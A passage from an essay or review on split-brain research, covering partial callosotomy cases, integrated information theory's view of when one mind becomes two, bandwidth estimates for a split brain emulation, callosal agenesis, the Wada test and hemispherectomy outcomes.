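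The other six kept the rear quarter to third of the callosum, including the whole splenium. Their visual areas stayed nearly as well connected as before, but their areas for touch and movement lost about as much connectivity as after a complete cut. So their remnants, though larger than BT's, did not preserve normal connectivity the day after surgery. This favours the idea that BT's brain changed over the years, although his age and medical history also differed from theirs.

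However, indirect routes seemed to help immediately. The frontal association areas lost less connectivity after a partial cut than after a complete one, even though both operations cut the callosal fibres that directly connect these areas. Roland and colleagues suggest that the areas were still communicating through the rear of the brain. BT may therefore have strengthened an indirect route that already existed.

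Roland's team found no sign of recovery two to seven years later, but they could rescan only three patients. Two had complete cuts, which left no callosal fibres through which signals could be rerouted. The third had a partial cut at age two and was rescanned under sedation at age four. One sedated child is weak evidence against recovery in an awake adult after six years. The two complete cases suggest that little recovers with time alone, at least over a few years.

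Bekir and colleagues also consider a threshold, a minimum number of fibres below which the hemispheres cannot reorganize around the damage. J.Kn. may have kept less of the splenium than BT. V.P.'s case is better evidence for a threshold because researchers studied her for years. Scans five years after her operation showed that she still had fibres at both ends of the callosum.

V.P.'s abilities fell between those of BT and patients with complete cuts. She had to say whether two circles were the same size, and was right on 35 of 40 trials when her left hemisphere saw both and 30 of 40 when her right did. When each hemisphere saw one, she was right on 45 of 80, no better than guessing. She was 77 per cent accurate at judging whether words on opposite sides rhymed if they both looked and sounded alike, such as "look" and "book". She was guessing with pairs such as "rule" and "tool", which rhyme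 but look less alike.

But V.P. could combine the meanings of words shown to different hemispheres. Funnell and colleagues showed "break" to one hemisphere and "fast" to the other, along with other pairs whose combined meaning neither word suggests. V.P. drew the combined object every time, while J.W., whose callosum was completely cut, never did. So some remaining fibres and several years were enough to give V.P. this ability, but not to restore ordinary comparisons of size or shape.

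Time and the number of surviving fibres could both matter, since a brain may need enough fibres before practice can help. Which fibres survive may matter too. E.B., who had lost the rear half of her callosum, still could not name objects in her left hand two years after surgery. She could match a touch on her right hand to her left, but not the reverse. The half she kept was far more than BT's centimetre, so the amount of tissue alone cannot predict how a patient will do.

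Nobody knows what BT would have scored a month after his operation. Repeated tests starting in the first weeks after surgery would show whether patients like him start out disconnected. Miller suspects that most of the reorganization happens in the first year, and his group has begun to follow patients over time.

### Whether one more cut could turn one mind into two

The number of fibres needed for normal test scores may differ from the number needed for a single conscious subject. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the second number is exact. It uses a quantity called phi to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In an intact brain, each hemisphere has some phi, as do the two together and many smaller groups of neurons.

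According to IIT's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the most phi is conscious. The theory bases this on the idea that every experience is definite, so there must be a definite answer to which physical system has it.

Suppose the left hemisphere has a phi of 10, the right has 9, and the two together have 15. (These numbers are made up.) The whole has the highest phi, so there is one mind. As a surgeon cuts through the callosum, the phi of the whole falls, eventually to 10.1, and there is still one mind. The surgeon then cuts a few more axons, and the whole's phi falls to 9.9.

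Now the left hemisphere has more phi than the whole, so the whole is excluded. The right hemisphere does not overlap with the left and has the most phi of what remains, so it is a second mind. This last step has reduced the phi of the whole by only 2 per cent but doubled the number of minds.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, made this argument at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium in March 2026, saying that the German patients with complete cuts have two minds and that BT has one. He also found it striking that BT's surviving fibres were at the back. Supporters of IIT think everyday experience depends mainly on a region at the back of the cortex that they call the posterior hot zone. The splenium connects the two halves of that region.

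BT's results fit this account, but they would also fit any theory on which one mind needs a good enough connection between the hemispheres. A supporter of global neuronal workspace theory could say that the remnant lets the two frontal hubs act as one workspace. Koch differs in claiming that the change is sudden, occurring between two almost identical brains. Each German patient has none of the callosal fibres, about a tenth of them, or well over half, so these cases cannot show whether the change is sudden.

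The theory also did not predict that BT's remnant would be large enough. Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, so nobody knows how many fibres the surgeon could cut before the number of minds changed. If BT had shown a full disconnection syndrome, Koch could have said that a tenth of the fibres was too few. The woman who recovered after losing the back half of her callosum may count against the emphasis on the rear. But her recovery was in behaviour, and signals from the back of her brain may have crossed further forward.

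Behaviour would not reveal when one subject becomes two, even if Koch is right. Cutting the last few axons would hardly change the information that passes between the hemispheres, so the patient would give the same answers just before and just after. Experimenters could find that test scores drop suddenly at some number of fibres, but they would need a further argument to show that the number of subjects changed at the same point.

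Someone who thinks unity comes in degrees can accept the same scores and scans. On this gradualist view, each cut makes the brain slightly less unified, and there is no single axon whose loss turns one mind into two. The gradualist would say that BT appears completely unified because the tests are too easy to detect a partial loss. Identifying which of five fingers was touched takes only about 2.3 bits, so the link between the hemispheres could lose most of its capacity and the patient would still score perfectly.

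V.P. is the kind of patient a gradualist would expect, since she could combine some kinds of information but not others. Koch could reply that she has either one mind with poor internal communication or two minds that exchange a little information. The gradualist also has to explain what it means for a subject to be partly divided, which is as hard as making sense of half a perspective.

BT's normal behaviour does not prove that he is a single subject either. It is good evidence of access unity for the things the researchers tested, because his speech and both hands could use information from either side. But two subjects with a fast enough connection could do the same. Each might receive what the other saw or felt in time to give the right answer, without either one experiencing the two sides together.

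This doubt applies to people with an intact callosum as well, since we also judge them to be single subjects partly from what they say and do. Most people would take BT's results as a reason to treat him like everyone else, and I think that's fair. Similar results from an emulation would be less convincing, because a designer could build two separate systems with a good link between them and train them to answer as one.

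### How much information the fibres could carry

A rough calculation shows what BT's case might mean for the connection between the two halves of an emulation. Suppose each half runs on its own computer and 200 million simulated fibres cross between them. When a fibre carries a spike, one computer sends the other a number identifying that fibre. A 28-bit number can distinguish 268 million fibres, so 30 bits are more than enough.

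If each fibre carries one spike per second on average, the data rate is:

200,000,000 fibres × 1 spike per second × 30 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits per second

This is 6 gigabits per second of simulated time, counting both directions. If BT kept a tenth of his fibres, the same calculation gives 0.6 gigabits per second.

The required bandwidth is proportional to the assumed spike rate. At ten spikes per second, the full callosum would need 60 gigabits per second. Fibre counts also vary. The highest that Fabri and Polonara (2023) quote, 800 million, would need 24 gigabits per second at one spike per second. The figure for BT also assumes that a tenth of the callosum contains a tenth of the fibres, which may be wrong because fibre density varies.

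For a given spike rate, 6 gigabits is a crude upper estimate of the information needed, because sending a full 30-bit number for every spike is wasteful. Suppose that spike timing matters only to the nearest millisecond. A fibre that fires at random, once per second on average, has a one in a thousand chance of firing in any given millisecond. According to information theory, describing its spikes takes at least about 11.4 bits per second, or 2.3 gigabits per second for all 200 million fibres.

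Real fibres do not fire independently. If many carry nearly the same signal, a computer can encode them together in fewer bits. Some of the variation in their timing may also be noise that the receiving hemisphere ignores. The amount of traffic that matters to behaviour is unknown and could be far below 2.3 gigabits.

Actual network traffic could exceed this estimate, because real messages also carry routing information and an emulation divided down the middle would need links for the smaller commissures, the thalamus and the brainstem. The estimate also does not cover how quickly each message has to arrive.

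On this estimate, BT's remaining fibres would carry 0.6 gigabits per second, hundreds of millions of times more than the roughly one bit per second that may cross between the hemispheres after a complete cut. Human cases provide very little evidence about capacities between these two. BT might still score normally with less capacity, and we cannot derive a minimum from V.P.'s poor scores because nobody has counted her fibres.

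A designer should therefore be cautious about using BT to justify a smaller link. He kept a particular set of fibres at the back, and may have needed years to adapt to them. An emulation that suddenly lost 90 per cent of its callosal messages might at first behave more like Risse's patients a few months after surgery, with its halves sharing what they saw but not what they felt by touch. If the lost messages came evenly from all parts of the callosum, no patient in these studies would be a close comparison. Compressing the messages would be safer than dropping them, because the receiving half could still get every spike.

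## Callosal agenesis: people born without a corpus callosum

In people with callosal agenesis, all or part of the corpus callosum never forms. The callosum normally reaches its final shape by about the twentieth week of pregnancy. In agenesis, the fibres that should cross the midline instead run from front to back within their own hemisphere, in strands called Probst bundles. These brains therefore develop from before birth without the connection that callosotomy patients lose. BT, by contrast, grew up with a complete callosum and lost about 90 per cent of it at 22.

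*Architects of the Developing Brain*, a 2026 review, puts the rate of callosal agenesis at 1.8 to 2.5 per 10,000 live births, but *Radiogenomics of congenital brain malformations* quotes a wider range of 0.5 to 7.5 per 10,000. Doctors probably miss some cases because people without symptoms may never have a brain scan.

### From no symptoms to severe disability

Outcomes depend heavily on whether the person has other abnormalities. In isolated agenesis, the missing or incomplete callosum is the only known abnormality, while people with complex agenesis also have other brain malformations or a genetic disorder. Rashid, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Agenesis of Corpus Callosum*, reviewed the records of 161 children and found more epilepsy, cerebral palsy and delays in movement, language and thinking in the complex cases. About half of the children had genetic variants associated with disorders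 of brain development. Having part of a callosum was not clearly better than having none, and cerebral palsy was less common in the children with none. The genetic disorder or the other malformations may therefore cause much of the disability that accompanies agenesis.

Half of these children were under three at their last examination, too young for most problems with reasoning or friendships to show. Campus Biotech's *A malformation illustrates the incredible plasticity of the brain* reports that a quarter of people born without a callosum have no symptoms, but closer study tends to find some. *Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* (Paul, Brown and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that followed 17 children diagnosed with isolated agenesis before birth, nearly all of whom had at least mild behavioural problems.

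### Why they are not like split-brain patients

Roger Sperry reported in 1968 that people with agenesis do not have the disconnection syndrome. Unlike typical callosotomy patients, they can easily name an unseen object held in the left hand, according to Medical Xpress' *Alternative pathways let right and left communicate in early split brains* (2014).

This does not prove that information crosses between their hemispheres. A brain that grows up without a callosum might develop speech on both sides, or stronger connections from each hand to the hemisphere on the same side. In either case, one hemisphere could feel and name the object on its own.

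Comparisons across the midline are better evidence, because they require some part of the brain to receive information from both sides. Paul's team reports that people with agenesis can compare simple, familiar items shown to different hemispheres. They even do better with these items on opposite sides than with both on one side, as people with a callosum do. J.W. could only guess in such comparisons.

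The exchange has limits, though. When a picture appears on one side, electrical recordings show no early visual response crossing to the other hemisphere. People with agenesis also have trouble comparing complex items across the midline. Paul and colleagues mention the theory that other routes can carry simple information but not complex information. The pattern resembles that of V.P., who kept a few callosal fibres.

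### Two hemispheres in step

Tyszka, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* (2011), scanned eight adults with complete, isolated agenesis and normal intelligence, along with eight controls of similar age and IQ. Each person lay still with their eyes closed during five minutes of functional MRI. The researchers measured how closely activity in 48 regions of the left hemisphere followed activity in the matching regions on the right.

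None of the 48 pairs differed significantly between the groups after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also looked for networks of areas with correlated activity, and found 20 in the agenesis group and 21 in the controls. Of these, 17 matched between the groups under a strict statistical rule. Most of the networks spanned both hemispheres, as they do in people with a corpus callosum.

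The study could easily have missed small differences. With eight people per group, a difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, even before the correction. Three regions near the midline at the back of the brain had weaker connectivity in agenesis, by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations, but these differences were not significant after the correction. They may be real or may result from the difficulty of aligning scans where the anatomy is most distorted.

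Still, the contrast with surgery is large. Roland and colleagues found a near-total loss of connectivity between association areas after a complete cut. The loss appeared within a day of the operation, so epilepsy cannot explain it.

Newer work has mostly confirmed the normal pattern. Provins, Tarun Nahalka and colleagues (2025), in *Structural mediation of the default-mode network in children with callosal agenesis*, studied a set of regions that are active together at rest. The regions formed similar patterns in 15 children with agenesis and 27 controls, but the timing of activity differed in one of the networks. The networks also related differently to the brain's fibre tracts, including the anterior and posterior commissures.

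A thin callosum may be worse for these networks than none. *Corpus callosum dysgenesis causes novel patterns of structural and functional brain connectivity* compared only 11 patients, some with agenesis and others with hypoplasia, in which the callosum is complete but thin. Those with agenesis had very few fibres between the hemispheres but normal functional connectivity, while those with hypoplasia had abnormal patterns of both structural and functional connectivity. In *Dynamic Interhemispheric Desynchronization in Marmosets and Humans*, a study of ten other people, activity in the sensory areas of the two hemispheres was out of step by 1.6 seconds in the hypoplasia group. This delay is between slow changes in blood flow, and is not the time a nerve signal took to cross.

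None of these scans shows that the hemispheres are exchanging information. Tyszka's team suggests that the thalamus or midbrain may drive both sides at once, much as a film did when split-brain patients watched it in the scanner. They also cite an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated parts of monkeys' brains to see which other areas responded. The responses closely matched resting connectivity within a hemisphere, but between hemispheres they were much weaker than resting connectivity would suggest.

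The scans are also too slow to reveal fast communication. Tyszka's team took one image every two seconds, while many brain rhythms repeat about ten times per second. *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing* found weaker connectivity in agenesis for rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second, both between and within the hemispheres. People with the weakest connectivity in some brain regions were also slower at verbal tasks and worse at planning and problem-solving. Activity in the two hemispheres may therefore be synchronized over several seconds but less well coordinated over a tenth of a second.

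### Other routes across the midline

The best-known explanation for Sperry's puzzle is that the developing brain builds other connections. In 2014, a group led by Fernanda Tovar-Moll and Roberto Lent compared six people with callosal abnormalities with 12 controls. The six recognized objects by touch about as well as the controls. Using MRI that infers the direction of fibres from the movement of water, the group traced two unusual bundles between the left and right parietal lobes. One crossed in the midbrain through the posterior commissure, and the other crossed through the anterior commissure. Functional connectivity between the parietal areas was related to the structure of these bundles, which the group took as evidence that the bundles carry information about touch.

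The evidence for this is weak, although Medical Xpress presented it as solving the puzzle. The midbrain bundle appeared in four of the six people and the forward bundle in only one. Of those with a bundle, only one had no callosum. The others had a partial or thin callosum, and BT's case shows that even a small remnant may be able to do a lot.

Siffredi, Preti and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting brain rewiring and plasticity in children born without corpus callosum*, looked for the same bundles in 20 children with complete or partial agenesis and 29 controls. They found each bundle in six of the 20 children. Four children had both bundles and 12 had neither. Of the 13 children with no callosum at all, six had neither bundle. Two of the controls also appeared to have the midbrain bundle.

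The children with the bundles did not have stronger connectivity between the parietal lobes than those without. The method sometimes produces convincing images of fibres that do not exist, and Siffredi and colleagues counted a bundle as present if the software traced even one line along it. They therefore question whether the bundles explain the normal connectivity. But they did not test how well the children could transfer touch from one hand to the other, which the bundles are supposed to support. If the children without either bundle can do this too, they must be using some other route.

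Van Meer, Houtman and colleagues (2016) describe another candidate in *Interhemispheric Connections between the Primary Visual Cortical Areas via the Anterior Commissure*, a connection between the visual areas of the two hemispheres. This connection could help explain why some people with agenesis have normal depth perception. It is harder to reconcile with the missing early visual response, unless only some people have the connection or its signal is too weak to appear in the recordings.

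The brain may also need less communication between its hemispheres if each can do more by itself. *Structural neuroplastic responses preserve functional connectivity and neurobehavioural outcomes* found stronger fibre connections within each hemisphere in children with agenesis than in controls. In the children with agenesis, the strength of these connections was related to verbal memory, attention and executive skills such as planning.

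### What remains difficult

People with callosal agenesis tend to have trouble with complex reasoning and social life even when their intelligence is normal. *Facial emotion recognition in agenesis of the corpus callosum* (Bridgman, Brown and colleagues, 2014) lists earlier findings of difficulty with humour, non-literal language and working out what other people are thinking. Brain activity that looks normal at rest may also become abnormal when a task gets harder, as the title of *Increased cognitive complexity reveals abnormal brain network activity* (2018) indicates.

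People with agenesis may not notice these problems. Miller, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive behavior in primary agenesis of the corpus callosum*, asked 35 adults without intellectual disability and their relatives to rate the adults' everyday skills. The adults rated themselves about as highly as other people their age do, but their relatives rated them below the norm in several areas, especially social skills. Relatives can be wrong too, but the gap is a reason not to rely only on what people with agenesis say about their own minds.

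The difficulty with complex comparisons across the midline suggests that some information in one hemisphere cannot be used together with information in the other, so access unity may be incomplete even in people who seem entirely ordinary. Missing jokes is not evidence of a second subject, since many people with a complete callosum miss them too.

### Whether one mind needs a corpus callosum

People with callosal agenesis live as one person and can combine much of what their two hemispheres receive. This suggests that unified consciousness may not need a corpus callosum. The usual argument for two subjects in a split-brain patient relies on the hemispheres failing to combine information, so it is much weaker when applied to agenesis.

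I think the conclusion is right but narrower than it sounds. Agenesis shows that no particular tract is necessary, at least in a brain that develops without it. The hemispheres may still need some fast link to form one mind, and other fibres may provide it. All eight of Tyszka's adults had intact anterior and posterior commissures, and everyone with agenesis who is awake and talking has a working brainstem. *Resting-state networks and the functional connectome of the human brain* points out that these other routes are often indirect, with signals passing through several neurons. Reaction times suggest that signals still cross between the hemispheres in agenesis, but more slowly.

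Researchers could test whether people with callosal agenesis rely on a fast link between the hemispheres by stimulating one hemisphere with a brief magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response in the other. A quick response that depended on where the pulse was aimed would be evidence of a direct route. If people who could compare items across the midline showed no such response, a slower exchange would be enough for those comparisons. If someone with agenesis later lost the anterior commissure through injury and then developed a disconnection syndrome, that commissure had probably been substituting for the callosum.

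It would be harder to show that one subject can exist with no fast link between the hemispheres. Much of the evidence that people with agenesis are single subjects comes from their ability to combine information from both sides. Someone whose hemispheres exchanged almost nothing would probably fail tests of that ability, and it would be disputed, as it is for split-brain patients, whether there was one subject or two.

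### Never having a link and losing one

A brain with agenesis differs from a normal brain in more than its missing callosum. *The structural connectome of the human brain* tested this with a "virtual callosotomy", deleting every callosal connection from maps of the fibre connections in normal brains. The results did not match the maps of people with agenesis, whose brains varied more from person to person than the deletion predicted. Their brains also had more local connections than normal, and weaker connections in some major tracts within each hemisphere.

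An emulation of someone with callosal agenesis could work normally without callosal messages, because the brain it copies developed without them. That gives no reason to expect an emulation of someone with a callosum to cope if those messages stopped while it was running, because its organization depends on them.

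## The Wada test: one hemisphere silenced for minutes

People with callosal agenesis still have two working hemispheres. In the Wada test, doctors leave the corpus callosum alone and anaesthetize most of one hemisphere for a few minutes while the patient stays awake. The patients are usually candidates for epilepsy surgery, and the doctors want to know which hemisphere handles language and whether the hemisphere that won't be operated on can form memories on its own.

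According to *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation of language*, the neurologist Juhn Wada first injected the barbiturate amobarbital into a carotid artery in 1949 to treat a patient with a prolonged seizure. The patient temporarily lost the use of language, which suggested a way to test which side of the brain controlled it.

### How the test works

A doctor inserts a thin tube into an artery at the top of the leg and guides it up to the internal carotid artery in the neck. X-rays with an injected dye then show where the blood goes. If too much crosses to the other side of the brain, the drug will affect both hemispheres. If it reaches the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, the patient may lose consciousness or have trouble breathing.

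The doctor then injects 75 to 125 milligrams of amobarbital over 5 to 10 seconds, and adds more in small doses if needed. In the version that *A voxel‐based asymmetry study of the relationship between hemispheric asymmetry and language* describes, the patient holds both arms up. Testing begins when the arm opposite the injected side sinks and electrical recordings show slow waves over the injected hemisphere. Slow waves on the other side, or weakness in both arms, would mean the drug had crossed and the test was invalid.

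The patient then tries to speak, follow instructions, name objects, repeat sentences and read. In *Language Lateralization by Passive Auditory fMRI in Presurgical Assessment for Temporal Lobe*, the language tests took less than five minutes. To test memory, the examiner shows the patient items during the anaesthesia and asks about them after it has worn off. One hospital shows eight items about 160 seconds after the injection and tests memory at ten minutes, according to *Comparison of Language and Memory Lateralization by Functional MRI and Wada Test*. Doctors can repeat the procedure on the other side, sometimes after only 30 minutes.

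The drug does not reach the whole hemisphere. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, notes that it typically enters only two of the three main cerebral arteries, the anterior and the middle. These supply the frontal lobe, most of the parietal lobe and the outer side of the temporal lobe. The third, the posterior cerebral artery, supplies the visual cortex and much of the hippocampus. The thalamus and brainstem also get most of their blood from arteries the drug usually misses.

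Electrical recordings fit this anatomy. *Quantitative analysis of the EEG in the intracarotid amobarbital procedure* (1994) reports the strongest changes in the front two-thirds of the injected hemisphere. Smaller changes appeared further back and in the other hemisphere, so the "awake" side was not working quite normally either.

Functional MRI has partly replaced the Wada test, because it can show which side is active during language tasks without a tube in an artery. *Diagnosis and Surgical Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* cites a study of 100 patients in which the two methods agreed about language in 91 per cent. The memory part of the Wada test has proved harder to replace. A scan also can't replace the Wada test for studying how much brain a subject needs, because it shows which areas are active but not what a person can do without them. Amobarbital is no longer sold in various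 countries, and many doctors now use propofol for the test instead.

### What patients do with one hemisphere active

When the drug silences the hemisphere that controls speech, usually the left, the patient typically becomes mute. Silencing the other hemisphere does not have this effect. *Assessment of language lateralization in epilepsy patients using the super-selective Wada test* points out that an injection on the language side does not always cause global aphasia, the loss of both speech and understanding. Some patients can still follow spoken instructions. This may be because the right hemisphere understands some language, or because the drug did not reach language areas towards the back of the left hemisphere.

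*Verbal and Non-Verbal Cerebral Processing*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, reports that an injection on the left impaired singing much less than speech. After an injection on the right, patients could speak almost normally but could not hold a tune.

Muteness makes it hard to judge how conscious a patient is. Doctors commonly use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye-opening, speech and movement, but someone who has lost only language would get a misleadingly low score. Meador, Loring and colleagues assessed 97 patients with a version adapted to avoid this problem (*Level of consciousness and memory during the intracarotid sodium amobarbital procedure*, 1997). Even on this version, silencing the left hemisphere impaired consciousness more than silencing the right.

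*Hemispheric asymmetries in arousal affect outcome of the intracarotid amobarbital test* (1999) describes a similar difference. Left-sided injections reduced arousal more often, according to both the examiners' ratings and the patients' own nonverbal ratings. The examiners' ratings fell further when the left hemisphere was injected second, presumably because some of the first dose was still in the blood. Many hospitals begin with the side where they plan to operate, so injection order could bias left-right comparisons. But the difference appeared whichever side the seizures came from, so injection order is unlikely to explain all of it.

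The left hemisphere may therefore contribute more to keeping a person alert. The right hemisphere could still be conscious when it works alone, since a drowsy person can have experiences. A test that relies on responses may also underestimate consciousness in a hemisphere that poorly understands what the examiner wants, even if speech isn't scored.

Meador's team found that memory was also worse after left-sided injections in the same 97 patients, and that those who were less conscious tended to remember less. Memory was also worse when the injection was on the side opposite the source of the seizures, which leaves the patient relying on the hemisphere that is more likely to be damaged. Some patients later forget that anyone showed them anything, though they may have been conscious at the time. *The clinical utility of failures of spontaneous recall during the intracarotid amobarbital* identified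 28 patients with this kind of amnesia. In 24 of them it followed only one of the two injections, and in 23 of those 24 that injection was opposite the source of the seizures.

The right hemisphere learns while the left is anaesthetized. In *Wada testing reveals frontal lateralization for the memorization of words and faces*, patients remembered faces better than words after left-sided anaesthesia, and words better than faces after right-sided anaesthesia. Julian Keenan and colleagues showed patients a blend of their own face and a famous person's and, after the drug wore off, asked whose face they had seen. According to The Scientist's *'I' is to the right*, patients chose their own face if the left hemisphere had been anaesthetized and the famous face if the right had been. This suggests that the right hemisphere can recognize the patient's own face, as Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel found in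 split-brain patients. But Keenan's patients answered when both hemispheres were awake, so they may have been interpreting a vague memory.

### Patients who do not notice that half the body is paralysed

After an injection on the side without language, a patient can talk but cannot move the opposite arm. Meador, Loring and colleagues (2000), in *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation*, questioned 62 patients in this state. Of these, 88 per cent were unaware of the paralysis, and 82 per cent at some point did not recognize their own hand and thought it was someone else's. Only 3 per cent had neither problem.

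The researchers asked the last 32 patients extra questions. Twenty-three thought both arms were in the air, although the paralysed one was lying on the table. Twenty-four could not recognize the hand as their own, but nine of these had correctly pointed to where the arm was, and five knew it was weak.

These answers conflict even though they came from patients with most of one hemisphere silenced. Timing may explain some of the conflict, because the drug was wearing off and patients generally recognized the hand again before they noticed the paralysis. Still, a person can apparently know some but not all of where an arm is, whether it is weak and whose it is. Nobody concludes from this that the patient contains three subjects, so it adds to Bayne's examples of conflicting responses from a single subject.

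Many patients were unaware of the paralysis, so if engineers paused most of the right half of an emulation and asked it whether anything was wrong, they should expect it to say no.

### Objects that patients recognized but could not name

In *Well-kept secrets of the right hemisphere*, Risse and Gazzaniga (1978) used the Wada test to study memories formed while only the right hemisphere was fully awake. Patients felt objects with their left hand while the left hemisphere was anaesthetized. After the drug wore off and they could speak again, they could not name the objects, but they could pick them out from a selection.

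Split-brain patients do much the same with an object in the left hand. But Risse and Gazzaniga's patients had an intact corpus callosum, and both hemispheres were awake when they answered. One explanation is that the right hemisphere stored the memory in a form that the language system could not search, because that system was inactive when the memory formed. If so, connecting two hemispheres does not automatically give each access to what the other learned alone. This would also matter for an emulation whose halves rejoin after running separately.

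The memories may simply have been weak. Everyone finds it easier to recognize something than to recall it unprompted, and a left-sided injection tends to cause more drowsiness. Loring, Lee and Meador, in *The Intracarotid Amobarbital Sodium Procedure*, found a similar pattern in 40 patients. Free recall was worse after left-sided than right-sided injections, but recognition scores did not differ. After left-sided injections, patients also more often claimed to recognize items they had not seen, so their memories may have been poorer than the recognition scores suggest.

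Kaplan, Meadows and colleagues (1994) reported results that are harder to explain by weak memory. They injected the drug into the posterior cerebral artery, so that it reached the memory areas the usual test misses, and showed patients four objects. Patients later recognized the objects better if the right hemisphere had been awake, but recalled the names better if the left had been awake, at least when their seizures did not start in the left hemisphere. If the right hemisphere's memories were just weaker, recognition should have suffered as well.

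By contrast, *Interhemispheric memory transfer in the intracarotid amobarbital procedure* (Perrine, Donofrio and colleagues, 1998) concluded that what one hemisphere had seen was available to the other. The researchers showed 32 patients words, pictures that were hard to name, and items that could be remembered either verbally or visually. After the drug wore off, patients showed what they recognized by speaking or pointing. If verbal memories were available only to speech and visual ones only to pointing, the type of item should have affected which kind of answer worked better, but it did not.

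The two studies may not conflict, because Perrine's patients had to recognize an item, while Risse and Gazzaniga's had to name one with nothing in front of them. Seeing the item again could give the left hemisphere the cue it needed to find the memory. Vision is also harder to confine to one hemisphere in this test, because the drug usually misses the visual cortex. Touch is easier to confine because the middle cerebral artery, which carries the drug, supplies the area that receives signals from the hand.

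A direct test would use touch on both sides and ask for names before showing any choices. Patients would feel some objects with the left hand while the left hemisphere was anaesthetized, and others with the right hand while the right hemisphere was anaesthetized. If they recognized both sets equally well but could name only the second, weaker memory for the first set would not explain the difference. The result would still concern only access unity, and everyone has memories they can retrieve only with the right prompt.

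### Whether one hemisphere is enough for a subject

The evidence that one hemisphere can be conscious on its own is strongest for the left. After an injection silences the right hemisphere, most patients can hold a conversation, answer questions about themselves and remember some of it later. They have serious gaps in what they know about their bodies, but few people would doubt that they are conscious.

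During a left-sided Wada test, when only the right hemisphere is awake, the patient usually cannot speak, is often drowsier and may remember little. But the right hemisphere can still learn faces, and some patients can sing. This is a problem for the view that the right hemisphere is an automaton, which seems to imply that a responsive patient has no experiences until the drug wears off.

The Wada test has the advantage over the surgical cases that it is reversible and lets doctors test both hemispheres of the same adult brain. The hemisphere that stays awake also has no time to take over the other's work, so it shows only abilities it already had. The test is therefore a better guide to a sudden loss than to a permanent one, where the remaining tissue might adapt.

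Sedation, lost speech and poor memory can make a conscious hemisphere look unconscious, so a patient's failure to respond is weak evidence of unconsciousness. A clear response is more convincing evidence of consciousness because it happens despite the drug.

Incomplete anaesthesia, by contrast, can make one hemisphere look more capable than it is. The awake hemisphere can still use the thalamus, the brainstem and the back of the other hemisphere. The drug also leaves part of the posterior hot zone, the region that supporters of integrated information theory emphasize, active on both sides. An ordinary Wada test therefore does not show that one hemisphere is enough, especially on their theory. Blackmon points out that the drug occasionally reaches the entire hemisphere, but even then the shared deep structures would mostly keep working.

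The test also cannot show how many subjects there are when both hemispheres are awake. Bayne's switch model fits the results, because the single stream of consciousness would stay with whichever hemisphere was active. Schechter's two-subject account fits them just as well. Blackmon argues that each hemisphere was already conscious on its own before the injection, but that conclusion needs an additional premise about how minds depend on brains.

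In an emulation, researchers could pause every simulated neuron in one hemisphere without sedating the other, then restart those neurons minutes later. They could do this with and without pausing the thalamus on that side to find out how much the remaining hemisphere relied on it. A right hemisphere running alone would probably still be mute, so they would have to ask it to answer with its left hand.

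## Hemispherectomy, and an emulation cut down to one hemisphere

The drug in a Wada test wears off within minutes, but some people live for decades with one working hemisphere. According to Blackmon, surgeons first removed a whole hemisphere in the late 1920s, and they still do so for severe epilepsy that comes from one side of the brain. An anatomical hemispherectomy removes the hemisphere, a functional hemispherectomy removes part of it and disconnects the rest, and a hemispherotomy disconnects it but leaves nearly all of it in place. After any of these operations, everything the patient says and does comes from the other hemisphere and the structures beneath it, whereas in split-brain patients it is often unclear which hemisphere is responding.

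NPR (2023) reported on Mora Leeb, who lost her left hemisphere to surgery at nine months. At 15 she played soccer, told jokes and competed in a puzzle tournament, although her speech was slow and flat. She is clearly conscious, so a brain does not need two hemispheres to support a conscious subject. Her case has less clear implications for someone who loses a hemisphere as an adult, or for an emulation of an adult brain cut down to one hemisphere.

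### Movement, sight and schooling

People who lose a hemisphere lose fine control of the hand and foot on the opposite side, and usually the opposite half of the visual field. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* reports that most patients who could walk before the operation can still walk afterwards, and that 73 per cent become free of seizures. Their thinking is usually about as good as it was before surgery.

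These results are better than one might expect, largely because the lost hemisphere was usually already diseased. Surgeons generally reserve the operation for people who have lost useful movement in one hand. In *Modified hemispherectomy for infantile hemiparesis and epilepsy*, all 43 patients had been weak or paralysed on one side since infancy. Many patients have also developed language in the healthier hemisphere long before surgery.

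Schooling after surgery varies widely. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes 23 patients, two of whom finished university and got driving licences. Six had cognitive impairment too severe for them to take part in social life, though most of the six had been severely impaired before surgery. All the others could attend an ordinary school or one adapted to their difficulties with movement.

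*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) gives individual test scores for patients who had a hemispherotomy in Bonn. Of the 26 patients, 22 had a full-scale IQ score. These scores ranged from 47 to 102 and averaged 73, compared with 100 in the general population. Eight patients scored below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. The table groups the 22 patients by the side and cause of their illness. Verbal IQ measures language-based ability, while performance IQ measures perception and processing speed.

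| Side lost and cause | Patients | Age at onset | Age at surgery | Full-scale IQ | Verbal IQ | Performance IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 | 3–6 | 7–19 | 61–82 | 60–68* | 67–100* |
| Left: porencephaly | 8 | 0–9 | 9–33 | 66–83 | 78–90 | 58–78 |
| Left: hemimegalencephaly | 1 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 69 | 54 |
| Right: porencephaly | 6 | 0–10 | 10–29 | 47–102 | 51–110 | 45–91 |
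| Right: other conditions present from birth | 3 | 0–9 | 0–10 | 68–94 | 75–107 | 66–78 |

*Three patients only.

Rasmussen's encephalitis is an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, usually in childhood. Porencephaly is a cavity in the brain, often left by a stroke or bleeding before or around birth. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere grows abnormally large.

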